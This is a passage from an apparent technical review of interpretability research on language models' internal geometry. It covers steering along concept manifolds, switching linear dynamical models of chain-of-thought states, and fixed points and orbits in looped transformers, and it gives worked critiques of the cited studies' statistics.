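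Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more generally, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, that autoencoders often redundantly mix two ways of representing a curve, rather than using either one cleanly. In one, a small group of features spans the whole curve, and in the other, each feature covers a local piece. This mixture could explain why increasing a single feature's activation often controls a model poorly, since doing so pushes the state off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has established that real representations meet the strict definition of a manifold, so the term is partly aspirational.

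### Moving along the curve and off it

Monkeys could not produce neural activity patterns outside their usual manifold within a few hours, but a researcher can write any vector into a transformer. This makes experiments easy but their results harder to interpret. For example, if natural states lie on the unit circle, copying the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as far from the centre as any natural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that exhaustive copying of single coordinates must produce such states in a simple setting, and reports that they are common in practice.

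An intervention that puts a model in an unnatural state can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which an intervention succeeded through a normally inactive pathway, and notes that other researchers dispute how often this happens.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama 3.1 8B from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, along either a curve or a straight line. The curve ran through the model's average states for the days between. The most probable answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday when they followed the curve, but tended to jump when they followed the straight line.

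A perfect circle with the seven days evenly spaced around it shows why. Tuesday and Friday are 154° apart. A quarter of the way along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, the direction from the centre has turned by only 12°, so the state still points close to Tuesday. The direction turns by 131° over the middle half of the line, and at the midpoint the state is only 22 per cent of its normal distance from the centre.

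Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the model's outputs strayed from the curve that its normal outputs form. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Across four tasks, it was on average 2.8 times as large along the line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast when changing the mean of the numbers a model predicts.

This result follows partly from the design, because the curve passes through average states that the model produces for the days in between. The researchers also ran a more informative test in reverse, choosing a path through the normal outputs and searching for internal states that would produce it. For weekdays, these states matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

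These experiments changed layer 28 of 32, well after the addition in layer 18, so they are consistent with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the circle of days can control which day the model names without being where the model does the sum. Feucht and colleagues' own steering experiment has a different weakness. To change the sum by rotating the circles, they had to enlarge them to ten times their normal size, which takes the state far from those that occur naturally. They also copied real states between prompts, which is better evidence.

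### Training a model towards the ideal curve

If a model computes with a curve, making the curve more regular should improve its answers. Todd and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in Llama 3.1 8B to move its representations of character counts towards a perfect helix, without scoring its output. The average error in placing a line break fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct line breaks. For questions about months, they trained the circular representations of the two numbers in the same way, and accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, slightly above the 71.9 per cent from ordinary training.

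The researchers then copied only the improved helix into the original model. The line-break error fell only to 12.9 characters, about a tenth of the full improvement from training. On the months task, copying the improved clocks raised accuracy only to 37.3 per cent, whereas copying the 16 directions that training had changed most recovered most of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes outside the curves that the researchers had set out to correct. A closer fit to the ideal helix did not guarantee better performance either. Ordinary training gave the lowest line-break error, yet the ideal helix then explained only 73 per cent of the variance in the count representation, up from 69 per cent in the original model. Training on the helix itself raised this to 93 per cent but left a higher error.

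## Looking for phases and trajectories in chains of thought

A language model can add two numbers within a few dozen layers, and researchers can trace the calculation from one component to the next. A chain of thought may run to hundreds of sentences, too many to trace this way. Several groups have instead recorded a language model's internal state once per sentence or token and fitted a statistical model of how that state changes. Many use a switching linear dynamical system, the kind of model that first revealed the line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus. They hope its switches will mark where the language model moves from planning to calculating, or from calculating to checking.

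### Several linear rules and a switch

Let xₜ be the internal state at the end of sentence t, usually reduced to a few dimensions, and let sₜ be the current regime, a number from 1 to K. The model has two parts:

P(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ

xₜ₊₁ = Aₛxₜ + bₛ + εₜ

The first equation gives the probability of each possible next regime, given the current one. If regime 1 is planning and T₁₁ is 0.8, planning lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sentences on average. In the second equation, the matrix A and the offset b depend on the current regime. Suppose the state has one dimension and A is always 0.5, while b is 1 during planning and −1 during checking. Each sentence then moves the state halfway towards 2 during planning and halfway towards −2 during checking. The noise ε covers everything else, including the random choice of words and any influence of earlier text that the latest state doesn't capture.

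The researcher chooses the number of regimes, K, often with a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and gives the program no labels. The program then alternates between estimating how probable each regime is at each sentence and refitting each regime's rule to the sentences that probably belong to it.

Fitting a switching linear model can find regimes even in a system that has none. A pendulum with angle p and angular velocity v follows one smooth rule, dv/dt = −sin p. This rule is close to −p when the pendulum hangs down and has the opposite slope when it is upright, so two linear rules fit better than one, and the fitted model would have a "hanging regime" and an "upright regime". A better fit with several regimes shows that one linear rule is not enough, but not that the system jumps between separate modes.

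### Four regimes in 40 dimensions

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer states of eight language models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, at the end of each sentence in their chains of thought. The dataset had about 9,800 chains with 40,000 transitions between sentences. The top 40 principal components explained about half the variance. Carson and Reisizadeh chose 40 to keep the fitting practical and did not claim that reasoning stays within those dimensions.

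A single linear rule predicted the next state with an R² of 0.51. The errors fell into several clusters, so the researchers tried a model that switches between four regimes. Its R² on new chains was 0.68 according to their text and 0.74 according to a table, where a one-regime model with the same 40 dimensions scored 0.58. They suggested that the regimes correspond to breaking a problem down, putting together an answer, exploring, and getting stuck in a failing loop, but did not check these names against labelled text.

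These chains average about four transitions. A phase lasting five sentences would fill a typical chain, so the data reveal little about how a model switches phases within a chain. The four regimes could instead correspond to different kinds of questions.

Hindsight may also inflate the reported accuracy. Carson and Reisizadeh define the regime probabilities using only past states, but compute them with a forward-backward procedure, which normally uses later states too. If the program uses the next state to choose a regime, it can appear to predict noise. Suppose each change is a random draw from a bell curve, and one regime predicts the average positive change while the other predicts the average negative one. Choosing the regime that matches the sign of each change would account for 64 per cent of the variance, even though the changes were unpredictable. The effect is much smaller in 40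 dimensions, unless a few of them account for most of the variation.

The researchers also discarded every transition of size 10 or less in their normalised units, to remove "jitter". This can create clumps. In one dimension, if changes follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, the filter removes about 68 per cent of them and leaves two groups, one positive and one negative. In thousands of dimensions, the filter removes a ball around zero, and the gap largely disappears along any single axis. The size of the distortion therefore depends on how many transitions the filter removed, which the paper does not report.

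Whatever that number was, the filter removed the small steps, which matter most for finding attractors. When a model holds a conclusion from one sentence to the next, its state changes little, and Sussillo and Barak looked for such slow regions in recurrent networks. A model fitted without these steps can describe large moves but is poorly suited to showing where the state settles. Dropping a step also either cuts a chain in two or joins sentences that were not neighbours, which changes the estimated chance of staying in a regime.

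A second experiment gives better evidence because it compared the regimes with a separate measurement. Carson and Reisizadeh generated about 3,000 chains of roughly 50 sentences and inserted misleading prompts into some of them. At every step, they asked the language model whether a false claim was true. Its belief tended to stay near 0 or rise sharply to near 1. For Llama 2 70B, a model with three regimes predicted the final belief with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for a small recurrent network. The split between high and low belief suggests two stable outcomes. But the misleading prompts came from outside at predetermined steps, so the experiment shows how a language model responds to input. The language model may not switch in this way when it reasons undisturbed.

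### Two studies that disagree about phases

*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also reports recurring transitions between hidden states across tasks and models. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether such states match phases of reasoning.

In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar compared the regimes with annotated phases using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when they match perfectly. The score never exceeded 0.005. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) found regimes that lasted for several sentences and lined up with stages of reasoning.

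| | Gupta and Kumar | Harrasse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | The same model and three other reasoning models, each paired with a base model |
| Problems | 997 mathematics traces | Three mathematics sets and one general set, with 500 to 7,473 problems each |
| Layer | 16 | 22 and 31 for Llama |
| Reduction | Principal components | A network trained to place neighbouring sentences close together |
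| Main comparison | Regimes against annotated phases | Reasoning models against base models |
| Main finding | Regimes follow position and token type | Regimes persist and match stages |

Both studies used the distilled Llama model, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The layer and the reduction method are more likely causes. Harrasse and colleagues also tried PCA and found that it broke traces into many short-lived regimes.

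They argue for using middle layers because the last ones mainly reflect the coming output, but the averages in their main comparison of base and reasoning models come from the last layers. At the end of a sentence, the last layer is used to predict the first word of the next one, so a regime found there could reflect little more than that the next sentence begins with *Wait*.

### Whether the failure shows that reasoning is continuous

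Gupta and Kumar conclude from their failure to recover phases that reasoning is a continuous process. Another of their results weakens this conclusion, because a switching model cannot recover phases that PCA has already removed from the data. They found no relationship between how much variance a direction holds and how well it separates the phases (a correlation of −0.025), and they say that this is why PCA discards the phase signal.

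For example, suppose a model's state has 100 independent dimensions. Ninety-nine of them each have a variance of 100, for reasons unrelated to phase. The last is near +1 while the model is planning and near −1 while it is checking, so its variance is about 1. The phases are discrete, but PCA ranks their dimension last, and any analysis of the top 20 components will miss them.

They did find some difference at phase boundaries, where the average shifted by 0.29 standard deviations along the second principal component. If boundary and non-boundary steps were equally common and followed bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff on that axis would classify about 56 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is a weak signal in one direction, and we can infer little from it about the others.

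Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, found that operations such as setting up a problem, breaking down a goal and making a deduction are separable in a model's internal states, most clearly in the middle layers. These states therefore contain some information about phases, but the phases need not be discrete. Height also separates most adults from most children, yet people pass through every height in between as they grow. To show that reasoning is continuous, researchers would need either a smooth nonlinear model that predicts new traces better than a switching model of similar complexity, or evidence that the state often lingers between the supposed phases.

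The annotations may also be a poor standard. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on general-knowledge questions, simple classifiers could read DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its internal states better than chance before it began reasoning. On harder science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually. A passage that looks like a calculation may therefore come after the model has largely settled on its answer, so a regime that doesn't match the text might still match the computation.

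### Persistence, position and the number of regimes

The positive result from Harrasse and colleagues needs the same scrutiny. Their most consistent finding is that reasoning models have "more differentiated transition structure" than base models. They measured this by the distance between each row of the matrix T and a row of equal probabilities. If the chance of staying in a regime is p, and no other transition is more likely than 1/K, this distance is exactly

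p − 1/K

It doesn't depend on which regime follows which. Putting the reported averages into this formula, with the effective number of regimes as K, gives almost the same distances as those reported. Each cell shows the base model first and the reasoning model second.

| Model pair | Effective regimes | Chance of staying | p − 1/K | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.60 |
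| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.43, 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.60 |

For the two smaller Qwen pairs, the distance rises because the fitting procedure selected more regimes for the reasoning model, while persistence barely changes. For Llama, it rises because the regimes last longer. The measure provides no evidence that reasoning models move through phases in a more orderly sequence.

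With the number of regimes fixed at five, regimes were more persistent in the reasoning models than in the base models in all 12 combinations of model and problem set. The difference remained when only problems that both models had solved were included. On those problems, regimes lasted an average of 2.9 sentences in the base version of Qwen 14B and 8.7 in the reasoning version.

Position in the trace could explain this too, because reasoning models usually write longer chains. Suppose the state simply drifts as the text gets longer, and the program divides every trace into five equal parts. A 15-sentence trace would have regimes of 3 sentences and stay in the same regime at 10 of its 14 transitions (71 per cent). A 50-sentence trace would have regimes of 10 sentences and stay at 45 of 49 (92 per cent). These lengths are invented, but the reported chances of staying for Qwen 14B on the jointly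 solved problems were similar, at 71 and 90 per cent. Gupta and Kumar found that their regimes tracked position, so the two studies may have detected partly the same thing.

None of the controls used by Harrasse and colleagues rules this out. When they shuffled the sentences, persistence fell and the switching model predicted worse than a single linear rule. Order therefore matters, but shuffling destroys a gradual drift as well as a sequence of phases. They also retrained the reduction network on random pairs of sentences from the same trace instead of neighbours, and the reasoning models still had more persistent regimes. This answers the worry that the network had learned persistence from neighbouring pairs, but the retrained network still learned to keep sentences about the same problem together, and the problem stays the same throughout a trace. A stricter control would compare traces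 of equal length and remove whatever position alone predicts.

In another test, they swapped the rules of different regimes, and predictions got worse. We should expect this with any fitted clusters, because the program assigns each sentence to the rule that fits it best.

The match between regimes and stages of reasoning is harder to dismiss. A language model labelled each sentence by its function, and in the smallest reasoning model one regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences expressing uncertainty and 68 per cent of those checking earlier work. The reasoning model used about five regimes fairly evenly on these problems, so both shares are far above chance. A sentence's position in the chain may still explain part of the match, particularly for final answers, which have a separate regime and come at the end. Comparing only sentences at similar positions would show how much of the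 match remains.

### Steering a model and choosing between attempts

Every 20 tokens, Harrasse and colleagues also steered a base model's state towards the regime most likely to come next in its reasoning counterpart. They tested this on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, Qwen 1.5B solved 60 per cent of the grade-school problems it had failed at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama 8B solved 46 per cent of its own.

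The comparison with zero is misleading because the researchers chose problems that the model had already failed to solve. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time. Eight fresh attempts without steering would then solve the problem at least once 57 per cent of the time. The researchers did not report such attempts, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from steering. A comparison with pushes of the same size in random directions would also show whether the direction mattered.

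The regimes look more useful for forecasting. In another experiment, Harrasse and colleagues started four partial attempts at each hard problem and chose which one to continue using a score based partly on the regimes. Combined with some restarts, this method beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 settings, by an average of 4.5 percentage points across all 12. In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas used another model's quality scores for each step to track three modes, called normal, insight and backtrack. This predicted success on grade-school problems about as well as strong existing methods. A switching model can therefore summarise how well an attempt is going even if its modes aren't separate mechanisms inside the language model.

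### An oscillation that independent points also produce

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, studied the path itself without dividing it into regimes. Anderson recorded the final-layer state at every token in more than 25,000 chains from two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The problems covered law, science, code and mathematics. The main measure of motion, called coherence, is the average cosine between one step and the next:

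vₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ, C = average of cos(vₜ, vₜ₊₁)

It was between −0.40 and −0.42 in all eight combinations of model and subject. Anderson took 0 as the value for a random walk and concluded that reasoning zigzags. The paper calls this a universal oscillation and attributes it to attention and feed-forward layers pushing in opposite directions.

A random walk is the wrong baseline here, because it assumes that each state equals the last one plus a small change. Suppose instead that every state is an independent random point with average μ and total variance σ². The dot product of two successive steps is

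(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) · (xₜ₊₂ − xₜ₊₁)

On average, the product of two different points is |μ|², while the product of xₜ₊₁ with itself is |μ|² + σ². Multiplying out the brackets cancels every |μ|² and leaves −σ². Each step has an average squared length of 2σ². In many dimensions, step lengths vary little, so the average cosine is close to

−σ² / 2σ² = −0.5

Both steps share the middle point, xₜ₊₁, which is added in the first and subtracted in the second. If xₜ₊₁ lies far to the right, the path usually goes right to reach it and then left. Points with no dynamics therefore seem to zigzag more than the language models' paths do.

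If neighbouring states have correlation ρ and this correlation fades by the same factor with each further token, the coherence becomes

−(1 − ρ)/2

A coherence of −0.4 corresponds to ρ = 0.2, so neighbouring states are slightly similar. Alternation would require a negative ρ and, in this simple model, a coherence below −0.5. The final layer mainly prepares the next token, and tokens change abruptly, so we would expect neighbouring states to share little. This would also explain why coherence hardly varied with subject or model size.

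The proposed cause, the alternation of attention and feed-forward layers, also occurs through the depth of the network, whereas the measurements compare final-layer states at different tokens. Shuffling the tokens in each recorded path would be a simple check. If coherence fell from −0.4 to about −0.5, the original order would be making the path smoother.

Anderson's claim that legal reasoning "crystallises" in the larger model also needs care. The number of components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance fell from 501 to 274. But the calculation used only states at the last token of the prompt, before the models had generated any reasoning, so it describes how they represented the questions.

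### Changing a sentence and running the model again

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Thought Anchors* (2025). To measure a sentence's importance, they had the model continue many times from the point just before it, then compared the final answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence. They counted only replacement sentences with a different meaning, since a paraphrase would leave the reasoning much as it was.

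Suppose 75 of 100 runs reach the right answer with the original sentence, and 40 of 100 do with a different one. The original sentence raises the chance of success by 35 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.5. An effect of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance with 100 runs of each.

They found that a few sentences, typically those that made a plan or went back on an earlier step, had a disproportionate effect on what followed. The result doesn't depend on choosing a layer or number of dimensions, or on assuming that phases exist. The model itself writes the replacement sentences, so the method also avoids the unnatural internal states that steering can create.

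Resampling a sentence while holding the earlier text fixed can show that the choice of sentence changes the answer. If a fitted trajectory often switches regime before a mistake, we can't tell from the trajectory whether the switch caused the mistake or both followed from something earlier in the text. Resampling doesn't reveal how the sentence affects the answer inside the model, though, and it can miss the effect of a sentence whose content the model would soon have restated anyway.

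The two approaches would work better together. Researchers could measure how the chance of a correct answer changes after each sentence, then test whether large changes occur more often at regime switches than at other sentences in the same positions. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a related method, which trains classifiers on the internal states of two Qwen3 models to find the point after which a failing attempt can no longer recover. The training labels come from repeated continuations of partial traces, so nobody has to decide from the text which phase the model is in.

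## Fixed points and orbits in models that loop over their hidden state

A looped transformer does extra computation by passing its hidden state through the same layers several times, rather than by writing out a chain of thought. For a given prompt, the update rule and the size of the state stay the same from pass to pass, so the model can have literal fixed points.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the prompt into vectors e, four layers form the loop, and two more convert the final state into a prediction. The state starts as random noise, and each loop computes

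sₖ = R(e, sₖ₋₁)

The number of loops in Huginn varied randomly during training, averaging about 32. Huginn solved up to 42 per cent of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K with 32 loops, and none with one loop.

A stable fixed point alone is not evidence that looping helps a model. In an earlier training run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. Such a model reaches a fixed point after a single pass and returns to it after any disturbance.

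### Orbits and drifts

Geiping and colleagues followed the hidden state at each token over many loops and plotted its first six principal components in three pairs. For most tokens, the state settled at a fixed point, more slowly for some than for others. For the token "3", in a question about a three-egg omelette, the state orbited in all three plots. For "wrong", in another prompt, it drifted steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states, so they depend on the prompt and the weights.

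The researchers suggested that orbits might work like the circular patterns some transformers use for arithmetic, and that a drift could serve as a loop counter. They did not test either idea. They chose the plotted tokens as examples, so the plots do not show how common such motion is.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, searched for orbits and drifts across the whole GSM8K test set. Without added instructions, about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. Geiping and colleagues had made their orbit plots using long instructions that describe Huginn as a careful and thoughtful assistant, and with those instructions the share rose to 0.14 per cent. With meaningless padding of the same length instead, it was 0.05 per cent, so length alone does not explain the increase.

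These figures probably leave out small orbits. The program counted a token as settled if the cosine between its state and its final state was at least 0.95 for 90 per cent of the loops. Suppose a state circles at a radius of 0.15 around a centre 1 unit from the origin. Seen from the origin, points on that circle are at most about 17° apart, so the cosine stays above 0.95 and the program classifies the orbit as a fixed point. A plot of principal components would show the circle because it subtracts the centre. Blayney and colleagues chose their thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them, although unsettled tokens were rare at every setting they tried.

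### Three models that settle and one that drifts

Blayney and colleagues also compared four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems, running each for 128 loops. The models were Huginn, Parcae, a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model, and Ouro, which loops all 24 of its layers.

| Model | Typical loops in training | Prompt fed back in at each loop | Behaviour over 128 loops |
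|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 | Yes | Settled |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | Yes | Settled |
| Parcae, 770 million parameters | 8 | Yes | Settled |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 4 | No | Kept drifting |

The distance between the state at each loop and the state at loop 128 must reach zero at loop 128 whatever the model does, so the useful measure is how early it falls. If the state drifted in a straight line at constant speed, half the initial distance would remain at loop 64. In the first three models, the measured distance fell rapidly in the early loops and then stayed low.

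Ouro's steps also became small, but small steps don't guarantee convergence. If a state takes steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the same direction, its distance from the start grows without limit even though the steps shrink towards zero. It is 5.4 units away after 128 steps and 7.7 after 1,280.

In the models that settled, each layer in the loop had its own fixed point. For example, consider a loop of two layers, where the first adds 4 to a number and the second halves the result. Starting from 0, the values at the end of successive loops are 2, 3 and 3.5, approaching 4. At 4, the first layer raises the number to 8 and the second returns it to 4, so the state is the same at the end of every loop but still moves through the same cycle between layers.

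The layers therefore keep working after the model settles. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and found that the pattern across layers repeated on every loop. In the retrofitted Llama, the pattern within a loop closely matched the pattern from first layer to last in an ordinary Llama (correlation 0.89). Ouro's pattern was also fairly regular over the four loops it was trained with, but changed substantially when they ran the model for more loops.

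Running the loop reveals only attractors, so finding any saddles would take a search like the one Sussillo and Barak used on recurrent networks.

### Feeding the prompt back in

A model with one number as its state shows why the prompt should enter at every loop. Suppose each loop computes

hₖ₊₁ = 0.5hₖ + e

The state settles at 2e from any starting point, so its final value depends on the prompt but not on the initial noise. If the prompt instead appears only in the starting state, with h₀ = e and hₖ₊₁ = 0.5hₖ, the state shrinks to 0 for every prompt. A more complicated rule could have several attractors, but the prompt could then affect the final state only by determining which attractor the state approaches.

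Ouro differs from the other models in several ways, so comparing the four models cannot show that the missing input causes its drift. Blayney and colleagues therefore tested untrained 12-layer networks. Feeding the input back in made the state settle under most arrangements of the normalisation steps, which rescale vectors inside a transformer. No arrangement was stable without the input. Ouro's arrangement was unstable even with it, so adding the input might not be enough to stabilise the model.

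One of the unstable networks appeared to converge when measured by cosine similarity, but only because the norm of its hidden state kept growing. Growing activations cause the same problem in ordinary transformers.

### What the linear condition leaves out

For models that do not normalise the looped state itself, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Be + R(xₜ, e)

The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over, B brings in the prompt, and R contains everything nonlinear. If we ignore R, the state converges whenever ρ(A), the size of A's largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Without the repeated input, A is the identity matrix and ρ(A) is 1, so the linear part doesn't make disturbances fade.

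ρ(A) is 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models. A mode that shrinks by a factor of 0.48 each loop falls to about 2.5 per cent of its initial size in five loops, since 0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025. The equation does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both normalise the looped state.

This calculation leaves out R, which includes the contributions of the attention and feed-forward layers. The stability of a fixed point depends on A plus the matrix of derivatives of R at that point. With a single variable, if A is 0.48 and the slope of R is 0.6, a small displacement grows by a factor of 1.08 per loop. If A is 1 and the slope of R is −0.5, the displacement halves on every loop. A value of ρ(A) below 1 is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the full model to settle.

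Blayney and colleagues got better evidence by training small versions of Parcae in which they replaced A with a single number that they set themselves. They trained the models with at most 16 loops. With the number at 0.25, the state stayed bounded and predictions remained about as good over many more loops. With the number at 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. How much of the old state carries over therefore affects whether extra loops make predictions worse, though it does not determine the dynamics by itself.

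### Whether the motion helps the model reason

Huginn makes much of its progress towards an answer before its hidden state settles. When Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the right answer to science questions from Huginn's internal states, the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. Geiping and colleagues found that the number of useful loops depends on the prompt. On a harder set of science questions, Huginn's accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, but after about 32 when it also included 25 to 50 worked examples. An orbit that continues after the answer has stopped changing no longer affects that answer, though the same motion might have helped earlier.

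*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) tests this in two small looped networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. As the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) approaches a solution, its state jumps back and forth along nearly a single line. The state of the other network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), spirals inward.

A slow oscillation can hold up everything it is connected to. Let u be the oscillating part of the state and e the rest:

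uₜ₊₁ = −0.95uₜ, eₜ₊₁ = 0.5eₜ + uₜ

Without u, e would fall to 1 per cent of its initial size in seven steps. With u, if both start at 1, e takes more than 80 steps, because u keeps disturbing it and fades by only 5 per cent per step. Park and Rusch prove that whenever the oscillation drives the rest of a linear system, the rest also fades at the slower rate.

To check this in the real networks, they used the same kind of intervention that tested attractors in flies and mice. They took a state close to a solution, removed only its oscillating part, and let the unmodified network continue. The network gave the same answer but settled sooner, by about the amount the linear approximation predicted. Removing the slowest mode cut FPRM's settling time by about a quarter, from 218 to 162 on their measure. They focused on cases where an oscillation was the slowest part of the motion, so the result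 does not show that oscillations always cause delays.

But accuracy fell when Park and Rusch kept suppressing FPRM's flipping motion before its answer had stabilised. The motion may therefore support the computation at first and only delay settling later. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than the speed-up, since repeatedly removing part of a network's state can do harm even if that part carries no useful information. Puzzles with one correct solution also differ from ordinary text, and nobody has shown that Huginn's orbits either support computation or delay settling.

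Park and Rusch then built a network, QRR, in which each token's state can rotate in a particular way without affecting the answer. Its test for when to stop ignores this rotation. QRR solved 97.9 per cent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while the published FPRM solved 91.5 per cent. QRR typically stopped after 27 steps, and FPRM after 122. FPRM also settled on a wrong answer in 8.9 per cent of puzzles, so reaching a fixed point does not show that a network has found the solution.

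### Training models to settle

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found the same problem in small looped transformers trained to add four-digit numbers. The models failed in one of two ways, depending on the placement of the normalisation steps. In one arrangement, the state grew until accuracy collapsed. In the other, it stayed bounded but approached attractors that gave wrong answers. To make the attractors both stable and correct, the team trained the models on the task while penalising large eigenvalues in the loop's matrix of derivatives and varying the number of loops. With this method, accuracy on addition stayed at 100 per cent however many loops they ran.

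They then applied the method to Ouro. The table shows Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K without further training, after ordinary further training, and after training with the stability method.

| Version of Ouro | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 75.2% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary further training | 76.0% | 80.1% | 60.1% |
| Training for stability | 75.9% | 82.0% | 74.5% |

When the number of loops increased from four to eight, the model with ordinary training lost 20 percentage points and the one trained for stability lost 7.5. Stability training reduced the damage from extra loops but did not make them useful, possibly because Ouro still receives the prompt only at the start. The more strongly its loop pulls different states together, the more it may erase the differences between prompts.

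The penalty is also only a rough guide to stability. Yang and colleagues apply it at intermediate states, because finding the fixed point during training would take too much computation, and they estimate the largest eigenvalue from how much the loop stretches one chosen vector. A matrix can stretch a vector by much more than its largest eigenvalue. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has only the eigenvalue 0.5, so every displacement eventually fades with repeated multiplication, but some first grow about ten times longer.

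Instead of running a fixed number of loops, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, have the model solve for the fixed point directly. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes an output y₀, and a smaller network T refines it. A numerical solver looks for the state y* that satisfies

y* = T(y*, y₀)

The solver combines several of its recent estimates of y* to reach it faster than plain looping would, and it stops when another pass would hardly change the state. Its path therefore differs from the one plain looping would take, so an orbit in the solver's steps would reveal little about the network.

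Training requires calculating how y* changes when the weights change. Because y* appears on both sides of the equation, an exact calculation has to include the effect of y* on itself. For example, if y* = 0.5y* + y₀, then y* = 2y₀, so raising y₀ by 1 raises y* by 2. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad save computation by ignoring this effect, which in the example would give a change of 1, in the right direction but too small. The approximation also keeps the memory needed for training from growing with the number of solver steps.

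An Attractor Model with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much text. A version with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples per task, solved 91.4 per cent of the same kind of hard Sudoku puzzles and 93.1 per cent of a set of difficult mazes.

As training continued, the first proposal y₀ moved so close to the fixed point that the researchers could remove the solver after training with little loss. In these models, the fixed point seems to matter more as a training target than as the end of a long calculation. Anyone looking for reasoning in the refinement steps of a fully trained model might find little movement to study, because the first network's proposal is already near the fixed point.

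### Hidden states in place of written steps

CODI and COCONUT also reason without writing out their steps, but they do it by feeding a hidden state in as the next input in the sequence, where an ordinary model would feed in the word it had just chosen. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) analysed small versions of both, with 124 million parameters each, on GSM8K problems. They concluded that CODI behaves as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system.

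Each model produces only six hidden states per problem, with five steps between them. The main measure of stability is the logarithm of the ratio of each step's size to the previous step's, which gives four values per problem. A negative value means the steps are shrinking. The measure stayed negative throughout for CODI but rose sharply above zero at one point for COCONUT.

Duraipandian and colleagues call this a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity, but a Lyapunov exponent compares two paths that start close together, while their measure compares successive steps along one path. Chaotic motion in a bounded region would score about zero on average, because its steps cannot keep growing, even though nearby paths separate quickly. Averaging the measure over a path also cancels every step size except the first and last. If the five steps have sizes 8, 3, 9, 2 and 4, the average is ¼ ln(4/8),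 or about −0.17, so the path would count as converging even though its step sizes jump up and down.

Another of their results makes a simple attractor less likely for CODI. In the original form of CODI, successive steps mostly pointed in opposing directions, and the states formed two tight clusters. Both patterns would appear if the state alternated between two regions, and Duraipandian and colleagues cite earlier work in which CODI's hidden states alternated between storing information and computing with it. Opposing steps alone are weak evidence of alternation, because a sequence of unrelated points also produces them, as in the chains of thought that seemed to oscillate.

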